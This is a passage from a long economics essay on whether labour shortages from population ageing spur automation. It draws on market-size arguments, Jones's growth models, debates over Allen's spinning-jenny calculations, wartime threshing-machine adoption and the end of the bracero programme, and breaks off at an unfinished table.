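Ageing reduces the number of workers much faster than the number of customers. In both the EU and South Korea, the working-age population has started to shrink before the total population. At this stage, firms face roughly the situation in the second row of the table above, with scarcer workers and nearly as many customers. Acemoglu and colleagues also attribute their results to the loss of younger people rather than to a smaller population, using deaths in the Second World War to separate the two effects.

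But the size of a market also depends on how much each customer can spend. Retired people live on pensions and savings, which are claims on what workers and machines currently produce, so if total output falls, somebody has less to spend. If the population falls by 10% but income per person rises by 11%, the total value of the market stays about the same. Total GDP is therefore a better guide than population to the size of the home market, and if automation fully offsets the effect of ageing on total GDP, that market does not shrink.

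Retired people also buy different things. They spend more on medicines and care, and many countries already struggle to find care staff. Ageing could therefore increase both the number of patients who need a lifting machine and the savings from using one.

Demand also comes from firms, which buy machine tools, and governments, which buy trains and weapons. Having fewer children does not reduce a country's need for military drones. Investment is a less reliable replacement for lost household spending, because firms invest in order to sell things later, and a shrinking country needs fewer new homes and shops. Governments can keep buying only while they can raise the taxes or borrow.

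### Customers abroad

An exporter hires workers at home but also sells abroad. Suppose a carmaker sells 10 million cars a year, 2 million of them in its own country. If the home population falls by a fifth and home sales fall in proportion, the firm loses 400,000 sales, or 4% of its total. Automation would then need to save only 4.2% more per car to give the same total saving. A firm that sells only at home would need a saving per car 25% larger.

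Some historical evidence suggests that wider markets encourage invention even when the inventors do not move. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) cites Kenneth Sokoloff's research on American counties in the early nineteenth century. After a new canal or a dredged river gave a county access to water transport, its inventors took out many more patents.

Companies that make machines sell them worldwide. If a country with 2% of the world's possible buyers of packing machines loses half of them, the inventor's market shrinks by only 1%. Likewise, if packers become expensive only in that country, the machine becomes more valuable to only 2% of its possible buyers. A shortage of workers in one small country is therefore unlikely to prompt the invention of many new machines, unless local companies invent mainly for nearby buyers. It can do much more to speed up the adoption of existing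 machines.

Adopting a machine also takes far fewer customers than inventing one. When a packer cost 36,000, the inventor of the packing machine had to sell 250 machines to recover its costs. If a warehouse that uses 20 of them loses a tenth of its orders, it needs only 18, but each of those still saves 2,000 a year.

Large machines are different because they cost the same when orders fall. Suppose a warehouse's sorting machine costs 300,000 a year and replaces ten packers at 36,000 each, which saves 60,000. If orders fall by a fifth, it replaces only eight packers, who cost 288,000, so it saves money only if a packer costs more than 37,500. Rural hospitals and bus companies face the worst form of this problem. Their customers live nearby, so as the area empties they may have too few customers to justify a machine, even though they cannot find staff.

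### People as a source of ideas

A separate argument for larger populations is that people invent things, and one person's use of an idea does not stop anyone else from using it. Economists call goods with this property nonrival. In Romer's example, engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a disk drive, and a factory with 100 workers then makes 100,000 drives a year. A second factory needs another 100 workers but can use the same design. The design costs the same however many people use it, so a larger population gets more out of each idea and may also produce more ideas.

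Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, applied this to the whole of human history. He assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something regardless of population size, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. He also assumed that for most of history better technology led to more people rather than richer ones. Together these assumptions imply that the larger the population, the faster it grows. World population roughly followed this pattern until recent decades, growing by about 0.04% a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1, 0.07% a year from then until 1600, and about 2% a year in the 1960s.

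Kremer's more striking evidence comes from the end of the last ice age, when rising seas separated groups of people who then had little or no contact. By 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. Their land areas, and so presumably their original populations, follow the same order. Tasmanians lacked several tools that mainland Australians used, including the spear-thrower. The last inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island nearby died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If size made no difference, the four inhabited regions would have only a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order. But the comparison covers very few places, and they also differed in their crops, animals and climate.

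Kremer's argument applies to groups of people who share ideas, which rarely coincide with modern countries. He points out that Belgium is rich because it can use technology that others invented, even though it has fewer people than Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A single country can therefore let its population shrink and still use other countries' inventions, but the world as a whole has no outside source of inventions.

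People in a smaller population might also be richer, and so each invent more. Kremer calculates that where land earns a third of income, a tenth more people would lower income per head by about 3%, so a smaller population would invent more in total only if each person's inventiveness rose faster than the cube of income. If the calculation includes capital and gives land a smaller role, inventiveness would have to rise faster than the seventh power of income. Fewer births are therefore unlikely to raise total invention through higher incomes alone.

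Smith cites Romer among the economists whose models link larger populations to faster progress, but in Romer's model progress depends on the total stock of human capital, which he measures by education and training, because skilled people do the research. More ordinary workers make each new design more profitable, but they also make skilled people more valuable in factories. In his main model the two effects cancel out, so research does not change.

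Romer (1990), in *Capital, Labor, and Productivity*, went further and showed that a larger workforce can slow technological progress if capital can replace a team of workers and managers more easily than workers and managers can replace each other. Extra workers then need extra managers, which draws skilled people away from research. In the same model, a shortage of ordinary workers would release skilled people for research, which supports the hopeful view of ageing.

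If human capital is what counts, better education can also make up for smaller generations. Total human capital stays the same if the number of people falls by 10% and average schooling rises by 11%. But schooling cannot keep rising forever because, as Romer notes, each person has only a limited number of years in which to learn.

### What happens if the population keeps falling

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, worked out what models of this kind predict when the population shrinks without end. In his simplest version everybody both works and has ideas, and technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of people. If the population falls by a constant percentage each year, so does the growth rate of income per head. Adding up all future growth gives a finite total, so income per head approaches a ceiling:

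y\* / y₀ = e^(g/η)

Here y₀ is income per head today, y\* is its ceiling, g is today's growth rate and η is the rate at which the population falls. If both rates are 1% a year, income per head levels off at 2.7 times its present level. If the population falls by 3% a year instead, it levels off at 1.4 times.

Jones also considers a version in which ideas become harder to find as technology advances. He bases it on case studies implying that, with the same number of people, doubling the level of technology cuts its growth rate to an eighth. The table applies his formulas to a population that either stays constant or falls by 1% a year, starting from 1% growth.

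| Income per head as a multiple of today's | After 50 years | After 100 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas equally easy to find, constant population | 1.65 | 2.72 | No limit |
| Ideas equally easy to find, falling population | 1.48 | 1.88 | 2.72 |
| Ideas harder to find, constant population | 1.36 | 1.59 | No limit |
| Ideas harder to find, falling population | 1.30 | 1.43 | 1.59 |

With another plausible set of estimates, the last figure is about 1.9. In these models, a population reaches a ceiling only if it keeps falling, because people in a small but stable population keep having ideas.

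The damage also comes slowly. If ideas are getting harder to find, a century of population decline leaves income per head about 10% lower than it would have been with a constant population. Income per head is still higher than today, but total GDP falls by nearly half because only 37% of the people are left.

Jones does not present this as a forecast, and several things could delay or prevent it. Ideas cross borders, so the relevant population is the total of all countries that produce ideas, which can grow as more countries begin to do research. Countries can also move more people into research. If 1% of the population were researchers today, a world shrinking by 1% a year could keep their number constant for a century by raising that share to 2.7%.

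Jones also suggests that automation and AI could produce enough ideas to keep living standards rising as the population falls. His result would then no longer hold, because it depends on people producing the ideas. But he assumes that knowledge is never lost. If it decayed at a constant rate, living standards would eventually fall.

### A worldwide decline

Smith's objection is strongest when the population shrinks worldwide, because there are no foreign customers to replace the lost ones and no foreign inventors to rely on. The economy with 100 tasks shows what could happen to automation in that case.

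| | Machines | Workers | Output with 50 tasks automated | Gain from automating ten more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original economy | 150 | 100 | 157.3 | 0.8 |
| A fifth fewer workers | 150 | 80 | 149.8 | 1.6 |
| A fifth fewer workers and machines | 120 | 80 | 140.7 | 0.7 |

The reward for automation doubles only while the number of machines stays the same. If machines wear out and firms do not replace them, the economy becomes a smaller copy of itself. Workers are then no longer scarce relative to machines, but the market is smaller, so the reward for automation falls below its original level.

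Jones thinks capital would shrink, because it wears out by 3–5% or more a year while populations fall by perhaps 1% at most. The effect of a long worldwide population decline therefore depends on whether automation makes new machines profitable enough to keep investment up.

Such a decline is now likely but some way off. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) estimate in *Terra Incognita* that women worldwide are probably already having too few children to keep the population constant in the long run. Because large generations are still alive, the population will keep growing for some time. According to MIT, the UN projects that a sustained fall will begin in the second half of this century.

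For now, the countries with the most severe labour shortages are in a different position. South Korea's workforce is shrinking much faster than its population, its manufacturers sell to a world market that is still growing, and its firms can buy machines that customers in other countries have helped to pay for. Over the next few decades, a lack of customers is more likely to discourage automation in its rural towns, which are losing people, than in its export factories.

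## High wages and the Industrial Revolution

Economic historians have long argued over why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain. Robert Allen argues that it began there because British labour was expensive. In the eighteenth century, British workers cost more, relative to machines and fuel, than workers in France or India, so a machine that replaced workers saved more money in Britain. British firms therefore bought such machines first, and inventors in Britain had the most reason to develop them. Hicks and Habakkuk had made the same general argument, but Allen also calculated what one machine, the spinning jenny, cost and saved in each country.

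In *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, Allen (2007) measures how expensive labour was by dividing a day's wage by the yearly cost of owning capital goods. He calculates that cost from the prices of iron, bricks, timber and building labour, the interest rate, and 5% a year for wear. At the end of the Middle Ages, the ratio was about the same in England and France. By the eighteenth century, it was up to two and a half times higher in England. Cheap coal also matters in Allen's wider theory, but not for the spinning jenny, which a woman turned by hand.

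In Allen's theory, invention required both high wages and a market large enough to repay the cost of development. Dutch workers were also well paid, but the Netherlands had no cotton industry, so a Dutch inventor of a cotton-spinning machine would have had no buyers.

### The spinning jenny in three countries

A spinning wheel makes one thread at a time. In the mid-1760s James Hargreaves, an illiterate hand-loom weaver in Lancashire, built a frame on which a woman turning a single wheel could spin 12 threads at once, and soon 24. Other people had already tried to build spinning machines, and Allen thinks the idea was the easy part. Hargreaves spent about three years getting the parts to work together, with money from Robert Peel, a small farmer and textile merchant. Allen estimates that development cost no more than £500.

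A jenny for home use cost about 70 shillings, while a wheel rarely cost more than one. Most buyers were women who spun part-time at home. Allen asks what return such a woman would earn on the purchase, and finds it from two equations:

J = sum over 10 years of (w × S − m) ÷ (1 + r)^t

S = Y × D × (1 − 1/P)

- J is the price of the jenny.
- w is a spinner's wage for a full day.
- S is the number of full days of labour that the jenny saves in a year.
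- m is the yearly cost of maintenance, which Allen sets at 10% of the price.
- t counts the years, from 1 to 10, because he expects a jenny to last ten years.
- r is the return, the interest rate at which ten years of savings just repay the price.
- Y is the number of days a year on which the woman spins, and D is the part of each day she gives to it.
- P is her output per hour on the jenny compared with the wheel.

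In Allen's central case, a spinner works 40% of a full day on 250 days a year, or 100 full days. The jenny triples her output per hour, so she can make the same yarn in 33 full days and save 67.

| | England | France |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a jenny | 840 pence | 2,800 sous |
| Wage for a full day | 6.25 pence | 9 sous |
| Days' wages needed to buy a jenny | 134 | 311 |
| Wages saved in a year | 417 pence | 600 sous |
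| Maintenance in a year | 84 pence | 280 sous |
| Net saving in a year | 333 pence | 320 sous |
| Return | 38% | 2.5% |

Other investments at the time earned about 15%, so the jenny was worth buying in England but not in France. For India, Allen calculates a return of −5.2%, meaning that the savings would not have repaid the purchase price. The Indian figure is much less reliable because he had to estimate both the price of a jenny and women's wages there.

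The other inputs are rough too. Allen found prices only for large workshop jennies and assumed that a small one cost half as much. He took the jenny's ten-year life and maintenance cost from a hand-spinning machine that the Indian government promoted in the 1950s. But he also tried nine combinations of working time and productivity, and the return reached 15% in eight of them for England but only one for France.

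On the same figures, an inventor would have had more reason to work in England. A woman there who wanted a 15% return could have paid about 830 pence, or £3.50, more than the ordinary price of a jenny. If Hargreaves had collected that sum on each one, about 145 sales would have repaid the £500. Britain had around 20,000 jennies by 1788. In France, on these figures, no home spinner would have paid even the ordinary price. Hargreaves could not collect, however, because he had sold jennies before he patented them and his attorney told him he would lose in court.

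French spinners had access to information about the jenny. Their government employed John Holker, an English exile, to bring in foreign techniques. In 1771 he sent his son to Lancashire for a jenny and had it copied. But in 1790 France still had only about 900 jennies, nearly all of them in factories with state support.

### Expensive workers or cheap machines

A spinning jenny was cheaper in England than in France, and the labour it saved was better paid. Crafts (2010), in *Explaining the First Industrial Revolution*, separated these two effects by converting the French figures into pence and swapping them with the English ones.

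| Return on a jenny | At the English price | At the French price |
|---|---|---|
| With English wages | 38% | 13.5% |
| With French wages | 24% | 2.5% |

The jenny would have paid at the English price even with French wages, but at the French price its return would have been just under 15% even with English wages. A jenny cost more days' wages in France than in England, and the price of the machine accounts for nearly two thirds of that difference, measured in logs. This does not refute Allen's claim, which is about the price of labour relative to the price of the machine, but it makes the jenny weaker evidence for the effect of expensive labour than it appears from the returns of 38% and 2.5%.

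Crafts also calculates a return of 29.5% on the jenny in Philadelphia, where both wages and jenny prices were higher than in England. Nobody invented the jenny there, possibly because the American market was too small or too few people had the skills.

The high-wage explanation also has a problem with timing. Crafts calculated that the jenny would have been profitable in England at a wage of 3.75 pence, which spinners had earned since about 1650, more than a century before Hargreaves invented it. Allen (2013), in *The High Wage Economy and the Industrial Revolution*, used newer estimates of spinners' earnings and found a return on the jenny below 3% at every date before 1700, 20% in 1700 and about 33% by the mid-18th century. On these figures, the unexplained delay is about half as long. Some of the rest may be the time it took to invent a working machine, since Wyatt and Paul reportedly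 spent over £50,000 in the 1740s on a different spinning machine that failed.

### The idle jenny

Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, objected to Allen's figure of 33 days' use a year. His formula keeps yarn output fixed, so a woman buys an expensive machine, uses it for a third of the time she used to spend spinning, and leaves it idle for the rest of the year. But Allen also writes that women bought jennies to earn more.

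Gragnolati and colleagues assume that a spinner who buys a jenny still works 100 days. She then makes three times as much yarn as before, and the extra yarn is worth 200 days' wages, whereas Allen had counted a saving of 67 days' wages. With every other input unchanged, the return rises to 139% in England and 53.5% in France. If they are right, French spinners should have bought jennies too, and low wages cannot explain why they didn't.

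Allen replied in 2011 and later summarised that reply in *Spinning their Wheels* (Allen 2018). He accepts that holding working time constant is more realistic, but points out that making yarn also involves cleaning the cotton, carding it (combing the fibres into a loose strand) and winding the thread. He concludes that, with these steps included, the jenny was still profitable in England but not in France.

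By his figures, a pound of cotton yarn took 2.07 days of work, including 1 day of spinning and 0.8 of carding. A jenny that triples the speed of spinning cuts the total only to 1.4 days, because the other steps take as long as before. A woman who does every step herself therefore makes about 48% more yarn, far less than the 200% that Gragnolati and colleagues assumed. Repeating their calculation with this smaller gain gives a return of about 22% in England, while in France ten years of savings repay only about half the price of the jenny.

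This reply holds only if the woman prepares all her own cotton. If she could pay neighbours to card it, she could keep the jenny running for her full 100 days, and the French return would go back up to 53.5%. Because French labour was cheap, she could easily have afforded this help.

She would then have had to sell three times as much yarn. In a second paper, *The Spinning Jenny and the Guillotine*, Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese argue that a spinner probably planned around the orders she already had, because guild rules and machine-breaking riots made it dangerous to undercut rivals. Their estimates of demand per spinner, based on raw cotton imports, are at least three times as high for England as for France in almost every year they can compare. They also estimate that 51% of English households in 1759 could afford cotton after paying for a respectable basic standard of living, compared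 with 22% of French households in 1788.

They argue that if the two countries had swapped sales, the jenny would have spread in France and not in England, while swapping wages and machine prices would have changed nothing. This is a strong claim, and it rests on import figures with large gaps and on the assumption that spinners made up the same share of the population in both countries. Still, they and Allen agree more than it first seems. English workers were well paid, which made them expensive to employ but also made them customers for cotton. In an ageing country, by contrast, workers may become more expensive while total spending falls.

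### What spinners and builders earned

Other historians doubt that wages were high. Humphries and Schneider (2019), in *Spinning the industrial revolution*, collected thousands of records of what women and children produced and earned by hand spinning, and concluded that spinners had no part in a high-wage economy. *Random thoughts on critiques of Allen's theory of the Industrial Revolution*, a post on the anonymous economic-history blog Pseudoerasmus, puts their estimate of spinners' earnings at about 4 pence a day, against more than 8 in Allen's work. On Humphries and Schneider's account, merchants met rising demand by sending wool and flax to increasingly distant villages, where they could find new spinners without raising pay. On this view, factories were built partly because women and children could do the work there cheaply.

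Allen's main reply is that the records show how much a woman earned between collecting the raw fibre and returning the yarn, but not how many hours she worked. She may have spun for only part of each day. He had always assumed that a typical spinner worked 40% of full time and so earned about 3.2 pence a day, which is close to what Humphries and Schneider found for the years after 1730. For the years before 1730, they have only 60 observations for wool, spread over 160 years.

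He also objects that many of their productivity figures come from spinning schools and poor relief, where the spinners were learners or women who could not support themselves. Women in those records typically spun 1–3 pounds a week. Women in the sample's one commercial business spun more than 10, though Humphries and Schneider say its yarn was poor. Allen separately checked his assumption of one day per pound of yarn against an American government survey from the 1890s. The survey timed cotton spinning by the old hand methods at 1.15 days per pound, close to his figure.

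Humphries and Schneider (2019) continued the exchange in *Wages at the Wheel*, calling Allen's picture of spinners' work ahistorical. They object that nobody knows how many women matched the "sturdy, hardworking" spinner on whom he bases full-time pay, and that he quietly dropped an earlier estimate of 12 pence a day for the years just before the jenny spread.

If Humphries and Schneider are right and 4 pence was the pay for a full day, Allen's original formula gives a return on the jenny of about 17% in England, still just above the 15% threshold. But French spinners, at 4.66 pence, would have earned more than English ones, and only the price of the machine would favour adoption in England. Pseudoerasmus points out that Humphries and Schneider revised only British wages. Similar work in French archives might lower French pay as well. Cotton spinners in Lancashire may also have earned more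 than the wool spinners elsewhere who make up most of the data.

Allen gives the more convincing explanation of why the machines were built. Women worked both the spinning wheels and the Hargreaves jennies that replaced them, so the lower their wages, the less money the jenny saved. Replacing higher-paid men with lower-paid women was a motive for the power loom, which came later.

Judy Stephenson raised a different problem with Allen's London wages, which underlie much of his comparison between countries. She found that historians had taken as builders' wages what contractors charged large institutions, and that the workers received 20–30% less. Allen answers that his wages for craftsmen match what the masters, who were better paid, received in her records. Including the lower-paid journeymen would reduce his craftsmen's wages by only 8%, and similar reasoning would reduce labourers' wages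 by 17%. He adds that most builders worked on piece rates and may have earned more than the daily figures.

Pseudoerasmus calculates that Stephenson's correction would raise real wages in Paris in 1750–1775 from about half of London's to about 62%, which still leaves a wide gap. The correction may also matter less for decisions to mechanise than for living standards, since a customer deciding whether to replace workers considers the contractor's whole bill, including his margin. It does not directly affect the jenny calculation, which uses spinners' pay.

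### Skilled mechanics in low-wage counties

A high wage does not make labour expensive if the worker produces more. If an English spinner earned a third more than a French one and made a third more yarn, the labour cost of each pound of yarn would be the same in both countries. Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda made this objection in 2014, and Pseudoerasmus thinks that Allen has never properly answered it. Some of Allen's own evidence supports the objection. He reports that English working-class men averaged about 172 cm in height in the eighteenth century, while the average for French soldiers had fallen below 164 cm by the 1780s, and that the English were more literate than most Europeans. Taller, better-fed and better-schooled workers probably got more done in a day.

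Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda think that Britain's advantage was its large number of skilled craftsmen, such as millwrights and watchmakers, who could build, repair and improve machines. In a study of 41 English counties they found that industry grew where such skills were plentiful and wages were low. Allen's figures fit this pattern, which is awkward for his argument. Between 1700 and 1760 a labourer in London earned three times what a family needed for bare subsistence, while a labourer in northern England, where cotton spinning grew up, earned only one and a half times that minimum.

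Allen can reply that his theory compares countries. Northern English labourers still earned 50% more than Italian ones, and a manufacturer selling to the whole country would produce in its cheaper regions. But his theory would be more convincing if the high-wage parts of England had mechanised first. Italian silk producers had also mechanised the twisting of silk thread before 1700, without high wages.

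Mokyr also objects, as Salter did, that firms want to cut every cost, and he cites a count of late eighteenth-century patents in which only 21% gave saving labour as a goal. The count is weak evidence, because an inventor who wants to make more yarn per day is saving labour even if his application gives another goal. Mokyr's more serious objection, which also follows from the theory of induced innovation, is that prices may steer inventors towards one kind of machine without making them invent more.

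Crafts notes that the two sides often describe different stages of the same process. Allen uses "macro-invention" for an idea plus the costly work of making it usable, while Mokyr uses the word for the idea alone. High wages may explain why developing the jenny was profitable, and skilled craftsmen may explain why the development succeeded and why later versions kept improving. Allen accepts part of this, granting that a better-educated population helps to explain why the Industrial Revolution happened around 1800 rather than 1400.

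### Recruits for the wars with France

Comparing Britain with France has the same weakness as Habakkuk's comparison of America with Britain. *Fighting for Growth* (Voth, Caprettini and Trew, 2022) instead compares places within England and Wales, some of which lost many more workers than others to the army and navy. Britain was at war with France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815, and at the peak the two services held about 350,000 men, or 10–14% of the adult male labour force. Few workers moved in to replace them, partly because people who left their home parish lost their right to poor relief.

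In *Where have all the workers gone?*, Caprettini quotes a writer in Yorkshire who reported in 1800 that recruitment had raised wages by 20–25%, and one in Dorset who wrote in 1812 that a shortage of labourers was the main reason for buying threshing machines. Threshing, which separates grain from straw, took up about half of all farm labour between November and March, and a machine raised output per worker fivefold. Andrew Meikle had invented a threshing machine in the late eighteenth century, but at first only farmers in northern England used it much.

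To measure adoption across the country, Voth and colleagues searched local newspapers for advertisements of farm sales, which often listed the machinery. They found 4,875 machines, of which 3,878 did work that people had previously done by hand, such as threshing, hoeing and raking hay. The other 997, mainly turnip cutters and machines that chopped straw for animal feed, did work that hardly anyone had done before, so they created jobs. The researchers took the birthplaces of soldiers and sailors from military records, then divided England and Wales into about 2,600 cells of equal size.

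Cells that lost more men had more machines that replaced manual work, but after adjustment for population, farming and other local conditions, they had no more of the other kind. This contrast is the comparison's main strength, because if recruiters had simply visited richer or better-connected places, those places should have had more of both.

Recruitment might still have been correlated with mechanisation for other reasons. For example, machines may have put labourers out of work and so pushed them to enlist. Voth and colleagues therefore used differences in the depth of the sea near the coast. Naval captains had to find their own crews and often took men by force, sending small boats ashore from their anchored ships. Large warships could anchor only in about 15 metres of water. So among places equally close to the coast, those near deep water lost more men, for a reason unrelated to farming.

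Two districts of Norfolk, 32 km apart, illustrate the method. Both had fertile land, about 1,000 people and a little over 40% of workers in farming. The navy recruited in Smithdon, which was 2.4 km from deep water, but not in Clackclose, which was 39 km from deep water. Smithdon had 14 labour-replacing machines and Clackclose had 7.

The table shows the effect of raising recruitment by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies from place to place. The effect on machines is also in standard deviations.

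| Comparison | Machines that replaced manual work | Other machines |
|---|---|---|
| All recruits, all cells, before adjustment | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Naval recruits near the coast, using sea depth | +0.57 to +0.92 | No clear effect |

Caprettini reports that doubling naval recruitment led to one extra machine per cell. This is a large effect, since the average cell nationwide had about 1.5 advertised machines.

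Several checks support the sea-depth method. Distance to deep water does not predict recruitment by the army, which did not need anchorages, or the location of commercial ports, whose ships were smaller. It also does not predict the use of machines in coastal cells where the navy recruited nobody.

The direction of the effect is better established than its size. The sea-depth estimates are three to five times as large as the simple ones, which Voth and colleagues attribute mostly to patchy records. They have crew lists for about a third of the ships and can place only about 30% of the sailors in those lists, and such errors make a simple comparison understate the effect. This explanation is reasonable, but the larger estimates also apply only to land within 15 km of the sea. Voth, Caprettini and Trew (2026), a later version of the study, concludes more cautiously that the evidence "suggests"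 that shortages caused adoption.

Skilled craftsmen mattered as well. Before the war, some districts had trained young men as wheelwrights, blacksmiths or watchmakers. In places with at least two such apprentices, the same loss of men led to noticeably more machines. Easy access to a local bank had a similar effect. Scarcity and skills therefore reinforced each other, which supports both Allen and his critics.

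Farmers bought threshing machines that already existed, and the study doesn't show that labour scarcity prompted their invention. But adoption may have helped local inventors improve the machines later. Voth and colleagues collected results for 306 threshing machines entered in agricultural competitions between 1841 and 1872, and found that counties that had adopted more machines earlier produced better ones. Inventors there may have learned from the machines farmers bought during the war.

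### More work than workers

UBS Center's *Victory of the threshing machine* (2023) raises the question of whether the retirement of today's large generations will speed up technical progress in the same way. The parallel with Allen's high wages is weak because Britain's workforce was growing, and workers became expensive because demand for them grew even faster. In the early nineteenth century, total output grew by 1.7–2.3% a year and output per head by 0.3–0.9%, which implies population growth of about 1.4% a year.

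Spinning shows this most clearly. Allen compares the number of spinners the wool industry needed, assuming all were married women working part-time, with the number of women aged 25–59.

| | Spinners needed | Women aged 25–59 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 89,000 | 488,000 | 18% |
| 1700 | 496,000 | 1,107,000 | 45% |
| 1770 | 786,000 | 1,271,000 | 62% |

Between 1700 and 1770 the number of women rose by 15%, while the number of spinners needed rose by 58%. Not every woman spun, and girls did too, so the ratio of spinners needed to women is only a rough guide to how tight the labour market was. But over the same centuries a full-time spinner's pay rose from about a third of a building labourer's to two thirds. Allen attributes Britain's high wages to a trade boom that its empire created, and notes that population and real wages rose together after 1600.

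If Allen is right, high wages can lead to mechanization, but the economy he studied gained workers and customers every year. His theory is therefore little help in judging Smith's objection.

The wartime evidence comes closer to the case of ageing, since the number of workers actually fell. The loss was also of a relevant size, at 10–14% of adult male workers, compared with the 8% fall the OECD expects in its members' working-age population by 2060. But three things made it easier for farmers to respond than it may be for firms in an ageing country. First, the government borrowed to feed the men who left, so farmers lost labourers without losing the demand for grain. Second, the army took mostly poor men, 43% of them day labourers, and many mechanics stayed behind, whereas ageing reduces the number of mechanics and engineers too. Third, farmers could already buy threshing machines.

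Population ageing can be foreseen, but farmers in 1800 did not know how long the war would last. The threshing machines they bought remained after the soldiers came home, and labourers had to compete with them. A witness from Buckinghamshire told the Poor Law Commission in 1832 that a machine could thresh in two months what had taken the men ten, and that farmers had cut their workforce as soon as they began using it.

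Voth and colleagues do not measure how much grain the depleted districts produced, so their results cannot show whether the machines made up for the missing men. In the earlier table on how much lost output automation recovers, the purchase of more machines rules out only the row in which technology does not respond at all.

The gains came slowly for Britain as a whole. Total factor productivity across the economy grew by less than 0.5% a year on average in the seventy years after 1760, and income per head grew by 0.3–0.9% a year. If automation today added growth at that pace to what a country would have had anyway, it could provide the 0.3 percentage points a year that the EU and Japan need to offset the effect of ageing on GDP per head, but not the 1.2 points that South Korea needs up to 2048. Modern machines spread much faster than spinning jennies did, so the gains today could be larger.

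Workers also shared unevenly in those gains. Allen reports that hand spinners' earnings fell from 12 pence a day in 1770 to 5 pence by 1795, although the 1770 figure is disputed. The real wage of building labourers in Lancashire doubled between 1770 and 1850, while the earnings of hand-loom weavers of worsted, a woollen cloth, fell to bare subsistence after 1830. Across the economy, average real wages stagnated for decades while profits took a growing share of income. Allen can reproduce both the stagnant wages and the rising profit share in a model where technology makes each worker more effective and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.2, well below the 0.4 below which such technology becomes labour-saving in Acemoglu's sense.

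Allen assumed the value of 0.2 to fit the record, so it does not prove that the new technology was labour-saving. A decades-long fall in the wage share, whatever its cause, would leave today's pension systems short of contributions.

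## Sudden losses of workers

A simple comparison of districts with older and younger populations cannot show whether a shortage of workers leads to automation. Employers in a district with many pensioners and many machines may have bought the machines because they ran short of workers. But the machines may have come first, leaving fewer jobs for young people, who then moved away. Or the district may have an old engineering industry that bought machines early and stopped recruiting long ago.

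A sudden loss of workers with an outside cause, such as a law, a flood or a war, gives better evidence because employers did not choose it and its date is known. Researchers can see whether firms behaved differently afterwards, and whether the change was larger where more workers left. Naval recruitment during Britain's wars with France caused one such loss.

Suppose one district loses a fifth of its farm workers in 1920 and its neighbour loses none. Over the next ten years, the number of machines per 100 farms rises from 10 to 18 in the first district and from 12 to 15 in the neighbour. The neighbour's rise of 3 is an estimate of what would have happened anyway, so the loss of workers accounts for the other 5 of the first district's rise of 8. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The districts may start at different levels, but the method assumes that they would have changed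 by the same amount without the loss. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they check whether the two districts changed by similar amounts before the loss.

### The end of the bracero programme

Between 1942 and 1964, agreements between the United States and Mexico allowed Mexican labourers, known as braceros, to work seasonally on American farms. After the Second World War the programme grew to almost half a million workers a year, on contracts of six weeks to six months. President Kennedy's administration believed that braceros held down the pay of American farm workers. In 1962 it sharply raised the minimum wage for braceros, and President Johnson's administration ended the programme on 31 December 1964.

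*Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2017) uses government archives to find the number of braceros in each state. In 1955 braceros made up more than a fifth of seasonal farm workers in six states, including California and Texas. The paper compares wages and jobs in these states with those in states that had fewer braceros or none.

If farmers had kept their old methods, losing the braceros should have raised farm wages by about 12% in a state where braceros were 30% of the workforce, or by about 3% if farmers could also buy more of the equipment they already used. But wages rose no faster in the states that lost the most braceros than in the others, and the data rule out both predictions. The number of American seasonal workers did not rise either.

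One possible explanation is that unauthorised migrants took the braceros' places, but Clemens and colleagues find little sign of this in the first few years. More than 99.5% of the braceros who arrived in 1963 and 1964 registered as returning to Mexico, and border arrests did not rise much after the programme ended.

Farmers' response depended on the crop. Machines that roughly doubled each tomato picker's output had been on sale since the late 1950s, but few growers used them. When the braceros left, Californian growers adopted the machines almost at once. Growers in Ohio, which the change did not affect, made no such switch. Most of the other crops that relied on braceros, such as lettuce, asparagus and strawberries, had no comparable machine. The table compares how production changed in the states that had relied on braceros and in other states.

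| Crops | Was a machine available in 1964? | Relative change in production |
|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes and cotton | Yes | Small, short-lived fall |
| Sugar beet | For part of the work | Larger and longer fall |
| Six other important bracero crops | No | Large, lasting fall in five of the six |

Clemens and colleagues explain the flat wages with a model in which farmers use an old method and a machine method side by side. Suppose a valley has 100 fields, and each field needs ten workers to harvest by hand or five with a machine.

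| | Workers | Fields harvested by hand | Fields harvested by machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 900 | 80 | 20 |
| After 200 workers leave | 700 | 40 | 60 |

Each hand-harvested field still has ten workers and each machine-harvested field still has five. An extra worker therefore adds as much to the harvest as before, and farmers have no reason to pay more. Wages start to rise only when the workforce has fallen to 500 and every field uses a machine. So a flat wage does not prove that workers are plentiful, because firms may already be replacing missing workers with machines.

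The machines in this example only partly make up for the lost workers. After subtracting the cost of the machines, the valley's income is lower by exactly the wages of the 200 people who left. Without the machines it would have fallen further, because each departure would have reduced output by more than the one before.

### More patents and cheaper land

Tomato growers bought a machine that already existed. San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, asked whether the end of the programme also led people to invent new machines. He searched the text of American patents for the names of 16 crops and found 2,563 harvesting and mowing patents from 1948 to 1985. He then compared crops that had relied heavily on foreign workers with those that had not. Foreign workers' share of seasonal work in 1964 ranged from 55% for lettuce to 2% for tobacco.

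Before 1965, patents for crops with high and low shares of foreign workers followed similar trends. Afterwards, each additional percentage point in a crop's foreign share was associated with about 3.3% more patents a year. A crop with a foreign share 16 points higher, a typical difference, gained nearly three more patents a year, compared with an average of about four. When San gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited more often, the effect of each percentage point fell to 2.3%.

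Patents increased almost immediately, and the effect reached its full size within three or four years. San infers that some of the inventions were nearly finished when the programme ended. But the effect lasted for at least 15 years, so inventors probably started many new projects too.

The effect was also strongest for the tasks that took the most labour.

| Type of technology | Average share of labour hours | Change in patents for each extra point of foreign workers |
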